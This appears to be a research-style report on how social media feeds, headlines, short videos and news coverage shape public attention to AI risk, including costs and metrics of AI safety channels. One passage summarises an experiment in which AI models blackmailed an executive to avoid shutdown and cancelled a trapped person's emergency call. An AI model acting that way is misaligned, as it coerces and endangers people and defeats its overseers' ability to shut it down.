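A title can only affect clicks among people whose feeds show it to them. Researchers first studied feeds by looking at which posts spread. In 2017, William Brady and colleagues reported that each word with both moral and emotional meaning was associated with about 20% more retweets in Twitter discussions of gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Later tests had mixed results. In 2021, Jason Burton and colleagues showed that this kind of data could also appear to support a deliberately absurd theory, that tweets spread because they contain the letters X, Y and Z.

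These studies also did not separate the effect of ranking from the effect of whom people follow. People who follow angry accounts will see angry posts however the platform ranks them. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tried to address this by collecting two sets of tweets for each of 806 American Twitter users, recruited in February 2023: the first ten in their engagement-based feed, and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each had come from.

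Tweets from the engagement-based feed expressed more anger than those from the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much tweets ordinarily vary). If the ratings followed a bell curve, a tweet from the engagement-based feed would be the angrier of the two about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if the feeds were equally angry. The differences were about half as large for anxiety (0.23), sadness (0.22) and hostility to the other political side (0.24). Readers themselves felt somewhat more anxious (0.12) and angrier (0.27), but also happier (0.12).

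The result about anxiety is probably the most relevant to AI, because a warning about AI may be frightening without being hostile to anybody. The experiment suggests that Twitter's feed would modestly boost such a warning. But tweets about AI could differ from the average tweet, and a short video feed could behave differently from Twitter's.

Milli and colleagues also asked people whether they wanted to see tweets like the ones they were rating. On average, they liked the engagement-based selection slightly more than the chronological one, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. The researchers then built each person a third feed from the ten tweets they most wanted to see. It was less angry and hostile than the engagement-based feed, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less criticism of the reader's own side. If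 feeds selected posts about AI this way, worried and sceptical users might both see calmer posts but fewer that challenged their views.

#### When researchers change the feed

Comparing two feeds shows which posts the ranking selects, but not how seeing them over time affects people. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested that effect by changing what people saw on X in the summer of 2024. The 1,256 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds as they loaded. A language model identified political posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic norms. The feeds stayed unchanged for three days. For the next week, the extension moved these posts down for some participants and added more of them for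 others, while control groups kept their usual feeds.

Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues point out that Americans' feelings towards the other party have taken about three years to cool by a similar amount. The estimates are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the group that saw fewer hostile posts runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees.

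The changes also affected people's moods while they were scrolling. On a 100-point scale, anger fell by about 5 points when people saw fewer hostile posts and rose by about 5 when they saw more. Sadness moved in the same direction, by about 4 points. The survey after the experiment found no significant difference in emotions, so these effects probably didn't last.

Removing most of the hostile posts did not significantly change how long people used X or how often they liked and shared posts. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. This is some evidence that platforms can make feeds calmer without losing revenue, although the experiment was too small to rule out a modest loss.

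In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested X's own ranking over a longer period. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned active American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of these users, 4,965 completed the study.

The results depended on which feed people had used before. Among the 1,206 who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm moved 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions on an index of policy priorities and current events. For example, 41% of those who switched had a negative view of Ukraine's president, compared with 33% of those who kept the chronological feed. Their engagement also rose by 0.14 standard deviations. Among people who already used the algorithm, switching it off had no significant effect on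 political attitudes.

Part of the explanation is that the algorithm had led people to follow new accounts, especially those of conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. This may also explain why a well-known 2020 experiment found no detectable effect on political attitudes when researchers working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. The experiment tested only the effect of removing the algorithm, which may already have influenced users by then.

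Neither feed switch on X affected how people felt about the other party, although Piccardi and colleagues found such an effect within a week. The two results are compatible, because their browser extension removed about 91% of one kind of post, while switching feeds changed many things at once. The seven-week experiment can't show that engagement-based ranking itself favours conservative views, because X's algorithm reflects many other choices by its owner.

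The shift in attitudes suggests that a feed could also change opinions about AI, which are perhaps less settled than party loyalty. X's algorithm also gave less prominence to traditional news outlets. If it treats posts about AI the same way, its users will hear less from reporters and more from people promoting a cause or building a following. We can't tell from the experiment whether that would make users more or less worried about AI.

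### Changing one person's feed and changing everyone's

Even the largest of these experiments changed the feeds of only a small share of a platform's users. Suppose a creator's posts on X usually get 100,000 views, and ten of those viewers join an experiment that hides the posts. The creator loses ten views and keeps posting as before. If X hid the posts from nearly everyone, the creator would lose most of the audience and have to write something different, move to another platform or stop posting.

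An experiment on individuals leaves out this response by creators. It measures how people react to a different selection of existing posts, which creators wrote for the existing feed. Even the chronological feed in Milli and colleagues' comparison was full of tweets by people who had learned what the engagement-based feed rewarded. The difference between the two feeds may therefore understate ranking's effect on Twitter as a whole.

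The participants' friends also kept their old feeds and could mention in conversation whatever the experiment had hidden. If everyone's feed changed, those conversations would change too.

The full effect could be larger or smaller than the experiments suggest. Creators might respond to a calmer feed by making calmer posts, which would add to the effect. But they might also learn to express the same hostility in words the filter misses, or their angriest followers might leave for a rival platform. Some negativity could survive any ranking system. *Differentiation Drives the Erosion of Positivity on Social Media* argues that people who want to stand out drift towards negative comments, because there are more distinctive ways to be negative than positive.

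A platform could learn more by changing the feed for whole countries or language communities and comparing them with others. This would still be an imperfect way to test the effect of AI content, since English-language videos about AI can reach viewers almost anywhere.

### What people learn from short videos

Feed experiments usually measure attitudes and emotions. There is less evidence on whether a viewer understands a subject better after watching a 40-second clip. Researchers also disagree on what counts as a short video. *Examining the Persuasive Effects of Health Communication in Short Videos* reviewed experiments on health messages in which the "short" videos lasted from 25 seconds to 20 minutes.

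There is more research on longer teaching videos, and it gives little reason to think video is a bad way to learn. *Instructional video versus text in undergraduate learning* cites a meta-analysis of higher-education studies that found small gains when video replaced other kinds of teaching and large gains when it was added to them. The results are less consistent when researchers compare a narrated video with its transcript. In one study, viewers and readers did equally well on an immediate comprehension test. In another, of students learning in a second language, those who watched the video understood and remembered more when tested later.

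In theory, video should help most in explaining processes that people can't easily observe, such as how a cell responds to an infection. An animation might similarly help people understand how a neural network learns. But most disputes about AI risk are about how likely something is and how good the evidence is, and video may add little to that. The students in these experiments were also trying to learn, which few people are doing when a clip about AI appears in their feed.

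A viewer may also feel informed after learning something false. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* reports an experiment that randomly assigned students to watch one of two videos about force. The videos were similar in length and clarity, but one was correct and the other was based on common misconceptions. Students who watched the misleading video learned less of the correct physics and picked up more misconceptions, yet they were just as convinced as the others that they had understood the subject.

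This result probably applies to AI better than most findings do, because it doesn't depend on politics or on a particular feed. A clear but mistaken account of why AI will, or won't, replace accountants could satisfy viewers as much as a correct one. They would then have no reason to look for a better explanation or stop watching the channel, and satisfaction surveys like YouTube's wouldn't reveal the problem. But the physics videos were lessons, and the experiment doesn't show that short clips produce more false confidence than long videos or articles.

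To find that out, researchers would need to measure knowledge and confidence separately. *Video- Versus Text-Based Psychoeducation in Web-Based E-Mental Health Programs* describes a suitable method. Participants learned about sleep and social skills from a video, its transcript or both. Before and after, they judged 30 statements as true or false and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. Someone who gets 18 answers right, or 60%, with an average confidence of 85% is overconfident by 25 percentage points.

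A similar experiment on AI could give each person a 40-second clip, a ten-minute video or an article explaining the same study on jobs, then test them immediately and again a week later. People would almost certainly learn fewer facts from the clip, because it would have to leave things out. It would be more useful to find out whether they were also correspondingly less confident in their understanding.

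### Effects on attention

The common claim that short videos ruin attention spans is separate from the question of whether viewers understand them, since someone can understand a clip and still find it hard to concentrate afterwards. *Swiping Disrupts Switching* compared participants who swiped through TikTok-style clips averaging 25 seconds with others who watched a 30-minute nature documentary on the same kind of phone. All of them then did a task that required switching between rules. The experiment found preliminary evidence that those who had watched the clips made less use of cues to prepare for a switch.

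The researchers tested people only once, shortly after viewing, so their results aren't evidence that years of watching clips shorten attention spans. They also excluded clips with political messages and didn't test what people remembered from the videos.

It is also hard to separate the effect of a video's length from the effects of an app's other features. *The Influence of Short-Video Usage on Prospective Memory* studies how well people remember to carry out an intention after 40 minutes of viewing. One group watched short videos that an app recommended based on their viewing history, while the other chose long videos and had to watch each one for at least ten minutes. Any difference between the groups could be due to the length of the videos, the recommendations or the freedom to skip. The distinction matters to a creator explaining something complicated about AI, because making a longer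 video changes only the length.

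## What posts, videos and news stories say about AI

Experiments on headlines and feeds test how people respond to content, not how much alarm or promotion about AI is published. To measure that, researchers use content analysis, in which they collect posts, videos or articles, sort them by tone or theme, and count them. These counts don't measure what people see or believe.

### AI and health on five channels

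The broadest comparison of channels, *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), covers English-language items about health and large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The items date from December 2022 to December 2024 and come from news outlets, research press releases, YouTube, TikTok and Reddit. The researchers searched for items containing at least one AI term and one health term. Many results were irrelevant because "abuse" was one of the health terms and people often complain about students abusing ChatGPT. The researchers therefore used a language model to screen all 62,783 items, and kept the 21,773 that discussed using these models for health.

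The researchers transcribed the videos and ran every item through a program that scores emotional wording from 0 (very negative) to 100 (very positive). YouTube and TikTok had the most positive tone. News had the most negative tone but was close to neutral on average. If the scores followed a bell curve, a random YouTube video would be more positive than a random news article about 75% of the time, and a TikTok video about 68% of the time. YouTube and TikTok creators also used more words like "definitely" and fewer like "maybe".

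The program scores a whole text rather than its opinion of AI, so an article about software that finds tumours early may score badly because it describes sick people. The sample also leans towards good news, because the filter kept items about using AI and would have dropped a video about whether AI could wipe out humanity.

### Single cases and general patterns

In his work on television news, the political scientist Shanto Iyengar distinguished episodic from thematic framing. Episodic framing presents a particular person or event, such as one copywriter who lost work to ChatGPT. Thematic framing presents the wider pattern, such as the national trend in copywriters' employment. An item can use both or neither.

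| | Items | Median length in words | Episodic | Thematic | Explains how language models generate text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 2,254 | 898 | 74.9% | 31.5% | Under 3% |
| Research press releases | 634 | 742 | 63.5% | 12.7% | Under 3% |
| YouTube | 3,559 | 3,228 | 42.9% | 11.6% | 31.0% |
| TikTok | 3,272 | 228 | 61.9% | 7.1% | 0.2% |
| Reddit | 12,054 | 297 | 49.8% | 6.2% | 1.1% |

In the health study, single cases outnumbered general patterns in every channel, by almost nine to one on TikTok and a little over two to one in the news. People tend to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind (the availability heuristic), so vivid single cases could make AI seem more dangerous or more useful than it is, depending on the examples.

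The software that identified the frames was trained on posts about immigration. On 100 items from the health study that people had also coded, it scored 0.78, where 1 is perfect. That is probably good enough to trust the gap between 62% and 7% on TikTok, but not a gap of a few percentage points between two platforms.

### How often risks come up

The most commonly mentioned risk was that a language model might give false, biased or misleading information. This came up in 78.9% of news articles, 76.1% of YouTube videos and 56.8% of press releases, but less often on TikTok and Reddit. Only 3.3% of TikTok videos and 6.2% of Reddit posts mentioned that AI might weaken the human side of care, although 26.5% of TikTok videos and 30.7% of Reddit posts discussed AI as a source of therapy or similar support.

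Length may explain part of the difference between platforms. Suppose every 228 words, the median length of a TikTok transcript, have a 10% chance of mentioning a risk. The median YouTube transcript is about 14 times as long, so it would have a 77% chance of mentioning one, even if YouTubers were no more cautious.

Length can't explain all the differences, though. News articles are much shorter than YouTube transcripts but mentioned the problem of bad information slightly more often. If YouTube videos differed from TikTok videos only in length, about 3% of them would explain how language models generate text, instead of the actual 31%.

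The smallest percentages are also the least reliable, because a language model did the coding. Suppose 10 of 1,000 videos mention a certain risk. If the model correctly flags eight of those and wrongly flags 2.5% of the other 990, it will flag 33 videos in total, or 3.3%, more than three times the true figure. Zhou and colleagues checked the risk coding by hand on a total of 100 items from all five channels, too few to show whether the coding was less accurate for TikTok.

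### Popular YouTube videos about AI

*Exploring Societal Concerns and Perceptions of AI* (Omeonga wa Kayembe, 2025) looked at YouTube videos about AI and society more generally. The study searched for "AI", limited the results to English-language videos at least five minutes long and no more than three years old, and ranked them by an index of views, likes, comments and channel subscribers. It analyzed only the titles and descriptions of the top 157 videos.

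The paper lists the videos under each of 11 themes. By a count of those lists, 53 videos, about a third, deal with a risk or its regulation, while 33, about a fifth, are openly optimistic or present AI as a convenient or productive tool. The largest single theme, new advances in AI, has 43 videos and mixes excitement with worry. Ethical and existential risks account for 23 videos and job losses for six.

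Alarm was therefore somewhat more common than open promotion in this sample. But the selection rules excluded tutorials, which probably contain much of the promotion. They also excluded distressing subjects such as autonomous weapons, which would have added to the alarm.

The paper also concludes that technical, speculative and news-related videos appeal to fewer people, but this finding is too weak to rely on. Words typical of these videos were associated with fewer channel subscribers and a lower score on the index, which may only mean that smaller channels make such videos. "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) and "conscious" were among the words associated with more views, likes and comments, even though both suggest speculative subjects.

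The statistics have other problems. The paper gives no correlation coefficients or significance tests. Its 2,001 keywords and five measures of popularity make about 10,000 possible correlations, and around 500 would pass the usual 5% test by chance alone. Some of the successful keywords, such as "monopoly" and "auctioning", probably come from a single video about AI playing a board game, so they show only that one video did well.

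The way the sample was selected can also create false patterns. A video from a small channel needed unusually high views, likes or comments to be included, so small channels will look better at attracting viewers than they are. The controlled headline tests are a much better guide to whether wording affects clicks, even though they were not about AI.

### Harms in the press

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, studied online news from six countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. They found 178,172 relevant articles but could download only 31,252, or 17.5%, mainly because of paywalls and dead links. The sample therefore favours free articles, which probably depend more on advertising than paywalled ones.

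A language model found at least one harm from AI in 12,385 of the articles, about 40%. The true share may be higher, because the model may have missed some harms. When the researchers read 300 articles themselves, they found that 77% described some effect of AI, good or bad, while the model found one in 67% of the whole collection.

Among American articles that reported a harm, 37% covered social, economic or environmental damage, including job loss and inequality, and 31% covered deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks and disinformation. Another 20% covered failures and dangerous capabilities of AI systems. This category includes chatbots with weak safeguards as well as AI that escapes human control, so the count doesn't measure how often the press writes about extinction.

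Priorities differed by country and political camp. Social, economic and environmental harms appeared in 45% of the South African articles but only 25% of the Israeli ones. In the United States, right-wing outlets emphasized misuse (43%) over these harms (26%), while left-wing outlets gave the two almost equal coverage. The two sides also often meant different things by misuse. Some on the right feared that the government would "make AI woke", while some on the left feared that AI would "elevate extremist content".

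### Jobs on X and Reddit

*Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (Bose, 2026) concludes that optimistic posts about AI and work get much more engagement than posts about layoffs. However, Bose's first search, for phrases such as "AI productivity gains" and "AI took my job", showed no significant difference between the two sides among the 392 posts that had any engagement. The optimistic posts had an average engagement score of 60 and the worried ones 55. The medians were 1.75 and 3, so most posts on both sides got hardly any response.

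Bose decided that keyword searches were too noisy and chose 20 accounts by hand. Ten belonged to executives, investors and researchers who were optimistic about AI, and ten to journalists, critics and others who stressed its harm to workers. This time the optimistic posts got 3.1 times as much engagement on average, and they also got more in a larger sample that combined both methods.

The optimists' posts came from accounts with, on average, nine times as many followers as the accounts behind the worried posts. Bose tried to correct for this by dividing engagement by the logarithm of the number of followers, but this reduces a ninefold difference to about 17%. Dividing by the number of followers would reverse the result, with the worried posts getting about three times as much engagement per follower. That would probably overcorrect, because large accounts usually get less engagement per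 follower.

The posts also seem to come from far fewer than 20 accounts. The average following for the 35 worried posts is 725,000, exactly the figure given for the largest account on that side, which belongs to a journalist. If the numbers are right, that account supplied all 35 posts. By the same reasoning, Google's chief executive supplied at least about 80% of the 61 optimistic posts. Bose also found no such gap on Reddit. The study doesn't show which side gets more attention on X.

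Reddit is a collection of separate communities, so findings about what its users say about AI depend heavily on which communities researchers choose. In the education communities that *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026) covers, 10.2% of the material was about personal career worries, such as which degrees are safe from AI, and only 0.9% was about AI replacing whole professions. *Stuck in the Turing Matrix* (2026) examined 8,263 posts, comments and replies about AI in a community called "antiwork". Common themes included the fear of being replaced and having to correct AI's mistakes. A community with that name is unlikely to be enthusiastic about AI at work, so these complaints are weak evidence of what Reddit users in general think.

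People who are pessimistic about one AI risk may be hopeful about another, so a single count of "alarm about AI" would hide how views differ by risk. *Why They Disagree* (2025) counted the conclusions that speakers reached about different risks. On jobs, 66 were optimistic, 36 pessimistic and 18 neutral. On existential risk, 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic.

### Selling ways to make money with AI

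Some videos promote AI by promising viewers an income from it, but most of the counts leave these videos out or mix them with other material. The closest figure comes from *A Preliminary Exploration of YouTubers' Use of Generative-AI in Content Creation* (2024), which found that about 20% of the videos it studied dealt with marketing, though some of these were probably ordinary advice for businesses.

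404 Media's *Inside the World of TikTok Spammers* describes thousands of people who use AI tools to produce cheap videos, and an industry that sells them templates, editing services and strategies for going viral. These sellers profit when people believe that making money with AI is easy. The investigation shows that this trade exists, but not what share of AI content it produces.

The health study offers slight evidence of the same appeal. Economic topics appeared in 26.9% of its TikTok videos and 42.4% of its news articles. The videos covered personal finances more, while the articles concentrated on companies and the wider economy.

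### What the counts can support

Videos about AI and health on TikTok and YouTube seem to promote AI more often than they raise alarm about it. Among popular YouTube videos about AI and society, alarm may be slightly more common than promotion. News coverage is more mixed, Reddit posts vary by community, and there is too little evidence about X to draw a conclusion. Most of the data end in 2024, so they miss two years in which AI became much more capable.

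Keyword searches make it hard to extend these findings to AI content in general. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) notes that entrepreneurs, journalists and others use the term "AI" to attract attention to their work. *Examining AI-generated historical narratives and their reception* (2026) found the hashtag #ai on about 52% of the TikTok videos it studied, which used AI-generated images to tell stories about history. A search for that hashtag would count a clip about a war as content about AI. It would also miss a video about losing work to "the chatbot" if the creator didn't use the tag.

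Platforms also limit what researchers can see. TikTok's research service supplies data about videos but not the videos themselves. It stopped working properly for Zhou and colleagues on 18 August 2024, so their TikTok data end four months early. They used other tools to download and transcribe videos, but had to drop 693 that contained only music or had no sound. Their method would therefore have missed a clip that showed a robot and the caption "your job is next" over ominous music.

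Researchers can avoid this problem by watching the videos themselves, but then they can't cover many. For *Science on the Feed*, van der Tuin (2026) coded 30 TikTok videos about science, AI and climate change. Even if those 30 were a random sample, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

Even with a perfect count, judging whether coverage is too alarming or too rosy requires a benchmark. A video that recommends ChatGPT as a therapist probably needs a warning, but one about a ChatGPT recipe hardly does. Expert forecasts don't provide a benchmark either, because an unlikely disaster may deserve a lot of attention if it would be bad enough. If researchers put the chance of extinction at 5%, that doesn't mean 5% of videos should be about extinction. One earlier study of AI news, which Anthis and colleagues describe, included "balanced risks" among its four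 categories of story, but using that category required a judgment about what counted as balanced.

For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars in 2020. The scholars thought that public stories tended to portray AI as either a threat or a miracle cure, and wanted more about its everyday uses. TikTok and Reddit now have plenty of posts about everyday uses, at least in health, but Zhou and colleagues worry that these posts contain too little about the risks.

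## How channels about AI win an audience

Counting videos shows what creators publish, but not why a few reach millions of people. Creators can see clicks, watch time and earnings that platforms hide from most researchers, and several who make videos about AI risk have shared theirs. What they report is good evidence of what creators pay attention to but much weaker evidence of what attracts an audience, because people with successful channels are more likely to share their numbers, and hardly anyone tests a change by publishing two versions of the same video.

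### A new word in the title

Drew Spartz runs Species, a YouTube channel about AI risk with more than 300,000 subscribers. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, he told other creators in 2026 that one of his videos had flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in its title with "murder". The video then got 10 million views.

It was about an experiment that Anthropic published in June 2025, which gives the new title some support. The researchers put AI models from several companies in charge of a fictional firm's email. In the main scenario, the emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair, and many of the models threatened to expose him. In a more artificial scenario, the executive was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the automatic call for help.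 Most of the models did so in at least some runs.

So "murder" is a defensible word for what the models chose to do in the story. But nobody was in danger, and someone who saw only the title might well think otherwise. The change also moved attention from the study's main result to its most contrived one.

Spartz's account is a single uncontrolled case, and he told it because the change seemed to work. In the Upworthy test of headlines about cannabis, the best headline got only about 1.6 times as many clicks as the worst. A better title is therefore unlikely to make an unpopular video popular just by getting more of the same people to click. The extra clicks could have led YouTube to recommend Spartz's video more widely, but the video may also have become popular for some other reason.

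Spartz reports his earnings in the comments on Abramovitch and Chen's *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025), a forum post that compares channels by value for money. He says he earned about $4 per 1,000 views on his shortest video (10 minutes) and about $7 on his longest (40 minutes). At those rates, 10 million views would bring in $40,000 to $70,000. He estimates that sponsors usually pay five to ten times as much as ads. A creator who finds a scenario about a lethal server room deep in a research paper therefore has a strong financial reason to put it in the title.

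Spartz has since moved away from AI news towards stories, including some about how AI might take over the world. He told the other creators that stories about AI disaster evoke "the most primal caveman emotion".

### Viewer-minutes per dollar

Most channels about AI safety, the field that tries to prevent AI from causing catastrophes, don't earn enough to cover their costs and depend on donors. Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen wanted to show donors what their money buys. Abramovitch and Chen proposed a unit called the quality-adjusted viewer-minute, and calculated how many of them each channel produces per dollar:

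$$\frac{\text{views} \times \text{length} \times \text{share watched} \times Q_a \times Q_f \times Q_m}{\text{cost}}$$

The audience weight, $Q_a$, is 1 for a person chosen at random from the world's population and higher for people with more money, influence or relevant talent. The fidelity weight, $Q_f$, reflects how important a message is and how well the video conveys it, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, one of the earliest YouTubers on AI safety. The alignment weight, $Q_m$, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches what the rater wants viewers to hear. Costs include the creator's unpaid time and are net of ad and sponsor revenue.

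One commenter applied the method to *Writing Doom*, a 27-minute film about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The film had 507,000 views. If the average viewer watched a third of it and it cost $20,000, then before any quality weights it produced

$$\frac{507{,}000 \times 27 \times \tfrac{1}{3}}{20{,}000} \approx 228 \text{ viewer-minutes per dollar}$$

Only the film's views and length are known. The commenter guessed the share watched, and the $20,000 is a prize the film won, which may be more or less than the film cost to make. If the film cost $10,000, the result would double.

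The quality weights can matter even more. Suppose a donor who fears AI gives the film a weight of 4 for its audience, 0.4 for fidelity and 0.75 for its message. These multiply to 1.2, which raises the total to about 274 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Someone who thinks the film spreads needless fear might accept the first two weights but give its message −0.5. The total is then about −182, which means that, by this person's weights, the donation does harm.

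Abramovitch and Chen estimate that good channels get roughly 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. By comparison, they estimate that a dollar buys about 8 unweighted minutes through YouTube ads and about 24 through a Super Bowl ad, after an adjustment for its mostly American audience. Paying people the average global income to watch would buy 10 minutes per dollar. The channels look like a bargain, but the people who run them chose to supply much of the data, and nothing shows how many similar channels failed.

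Some of the original figures were also badly wrong. Miles calculated that the ranking understated his value for money by a factor of about 12 to 15, because it overstated his funding and left out his videos on another channel. The ranking listed the TikTok clips of Michaël Trazzi, who posts excerpts from interviews about AI, at 18 per dollar. Trazzi replied that the estimate of his watch time was about ten times too low. With his figure for watch time and Abramovitch's for costs, the clips produced about 160 viewer-minutes per dollar before weighting. Abramovitch had given them a combined quality weight of 0.1, while Trazzi thought they deserved 1. Even with the same watch time and costs, the result was therefore about 16 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar with Abramovitch's weight and 160 with Trazzi's.

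None of the weights measures whether a video is true. A clear and persuasive video that is wrong can score well on fidelity, and it will score well on alignment if the rater makes the same mistake.

#### Watching and acting

In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, Trazzi (2025) argues that watch time is the wrong measure for donors who want viewers to act. His main example is a video by a small channel, Siliconversations, that urged viewers to email their political representatives about AI. The video led to more than 2,000 emails from about 80,000 views, or about one for every 40 views. A much more polished film by the channel Rational Animations, made with the same campaign group, got 1.4 million views but led to far fewer emails, less than one for every 700 views.

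These figures are also uncontrolled, and Trazzi chose the example because the response was so large. Siliconversations may have had viewers who were already worried, and its whole video was about sending the email, which took viewers as little as 17 seconds. Trazzi also acknowledges that counting immediate actions could be short-sighted, since a video may be the first step in a career change that takes years.

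Abramovitch accepts that donors ultimately want audiences to think, change careers, protest or write to governments. He defends viewer-minutes as an imperfect proxy for engagement, and plans to give articles and books more weight because reading them takes more effort. Chen says that he and Abramovitch are more confident about the relative rankings than about the value of one quality-adjusted minute. But the corrections from Miles and Trazzi were large enough to cast doubt on the rankings too.

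The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that publicizes AI risk mainly through newspapers and magazines, described a more direct approach in the comments. The group surveyed people about its articles and videos, and reports that on average 22% came to see AI as an existential risk and still thought so later. It estimated that it had persuaded 1.8 million people, which implies an audience of about 8 million. That number is based mostly on circulation figures, so it includes many people who never read the article. The estimate also depends on people who glance at a newspaper responding the same way as survey participants.

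Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* already uses viewer-minutes as a selling point. It says that a dollar buys about 120 of them and calls this "an opportunity for attention arbitrage". A donor who pays for viewer-minutes gives creators much the same incentive as a feed that ranks by watch time, unless the quality weights are strict enough to change which videos get funded.

### AI in Context

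80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity that concentrates on AI risk, launched the YouTube channel AI in Context in 2025. It expected 15,000 to 50,000 views for its first long video, a retelling of the AI 2027 scenario, and got 8.9 million by December of that year. Its next was about the time Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler".

| | AI 2027 video | MechaHitler video |
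|---|---|---|
| Views by December 2025 | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Watch time | 1.4 million hours | 419,000 hours |
| Average share watched | 29% | 35% |
| Likes per 100 views | About 4 | About 6 |
| Cost, including staff time | About $160,000 | About $174,000 |
| Viewer-minutes per dollar, unweighted | 525 | 144 |

The last row is calculated from the charity's figures for watch time and cost. Both results are impressive, but the charity is reporting on its own success, and the two videos cover different subjects, so they don't provide a controlled comparison.

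80,000 Hours thinks the AI 2027 video did well because it told a story, looked like a film, opened strongly and had a moving ending. It also credits the presenter, Aric Floyd, a former actor. The charity announced the video in a newsletter sent to 500,000 people, then kept trying new titles and thumbnails with YouTube's testing tool, which it considers crucial.

Comparing the two videos makes these explanations less certain. A larger share of people who saw the MechaHitler video's title clicked on it, and those who did watched more of it and liked it more often than viewers of the AI 2027 video. It still got less than a third of the views. 80,000 Hours suggests that people shared it less, since only 1.1% of its traffic came from outside YouTube, compared with 4% for the AI 2027 video. But those shares amount to about 30,000 and 360,000 views, which leaves most of the 6.2 million gap unexplained.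 Sharing could account for more of the gap if early visitors from outside YouTube led it to recommend the AI 2027 video, but the figures can't show whether that happened.

80,000 Hours guesses that an hour of viewing is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website. Each hour people spent watching the AI 2027 video cost about 11 cents, so the equivalent of an hour's reading cost between 34 cents and $34. The charity thinks even the higher figure compares well with its other programmes, but says it lacks good data on who watches and whether they do anything differently afterwards.

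#### What the AI 2027 video left out

AI 2027 began as a written scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and several colleagues. In it, AI systems take over AI research and soon become far more capable than people. In one of its two endings, they wipe out humanity. One critic argued that the video about it should have mentioned that the forecast depends heavily on its authors' judgement, and that other critics say the structure of the model leads to an early date almost regardless of the data. The critic also wanted the video to explain that the forecast extrapolates from a graph by METR, a research group that measures how long a task AI can complete, and that some researchers dispute the methods behind the graph.

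The critic also thought the video implied more agreement among experts than there was, and cited a 2025 survey in which 76% of respondents doubted that existing approaches would scale up to artificial general intelligence. The complaint is about what viewers in 2025 needed to know to judge the forecast, so the large advances in AI since then don't invalidate it, though they do make the survey a poor guide to what is possible now.

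Storytelling may make such omissions more likely. A story presents events as simply following one another, while a forecast should include how likely each step is. If a scenario has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the whole sequence has only about a 33% chance. But a narrator who stops at every step to explain the odds will probably lose viewers. If 80,000 Hours is right that the story kept people watching, caveats would have driven some of them away.

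### A video every day

AI in Context spends nine to eleven weeks on a video, while creators at Plz Don't Kill Us, a residency in Berkeley, California, had to post a short one every day. According to Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us*, nearly 60 creators lived there rent-free in July 2026, and anyone who hadn't posted a video of at least 15 seconds by 11:59 pm had to leave. The videos could be about almost anything, as long as they weren't needlessly cruel or carelessly misinformed.

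The rule makes sense if success on TikTok is mostly luck. Suppose each video has a one in 1,000 chance of passing a million views. A person who posts once a week has about a 5% chance of a hit in a year. If 60 people post every day for a month, they make 1,860 videos and have about an 84% chance of at least one hit between them. A creator who thinks this way will spend little time improving or checking any single video.

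Most of the residents never had a viral video. The big success about AI was a TikTok by Avisha NessAiver, already a skilled science communicator, that corrected false claims about how much water data centres use. It got more than 6 million views and 800,000 likes, whereas a long and influential essay on the same subject by the writer Andy Masley had received 452 likes. NessAiver later posted a follow-up that added nuance, but *Transformer* doesn't report how many people watched it.

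This shows that a correction can find a huge audience, and that reassurance can spread as well as alarm. But it was one success among perhaps 1,800 videos, so it doesn't show that corrections usually find a huge audience. The most viewed video on the residency's feed was a sketch about a best friend, and another hit showed a resident trying to make salt from his tears.

The organizers worried about pressuring the residents and told them repeatedly that they didn't have to post about AI. One organizer, Ronny Fernandez, said he would encourage anyone who wanted to argue against taking existential risk seriously. But *Transformer*'s reporter watched hundreds of the videos and never saw one that made that argument. The residents may already have agreed with the organizers when they applied, or they may have adapted to the people who were housing them. Fernandez recognized that residents who found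 him or his co-founder cool would have some incentive to agree with them. The reputational pressure that Kuran and Sunstein describe could work this way without anyone giving an instruction.

One organizer hoped the residency would produce more views per dollar than paid advertising, but the organizers had not yet fully reviewed the programme when it ended. Critics have accused programmes like this of astroturfing, or making a funded campaign look like a grassroots one.

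### Whether short clips persuade

The ranking of channels started an argument about clips because its results depend heavily on the unit of measurement. When the commenter Michael Dickens ranked the same channels by views per dollar instead of viewer-minutes, Trazzi's TikTok clips came first with 217 and AI in Context came second with 36.

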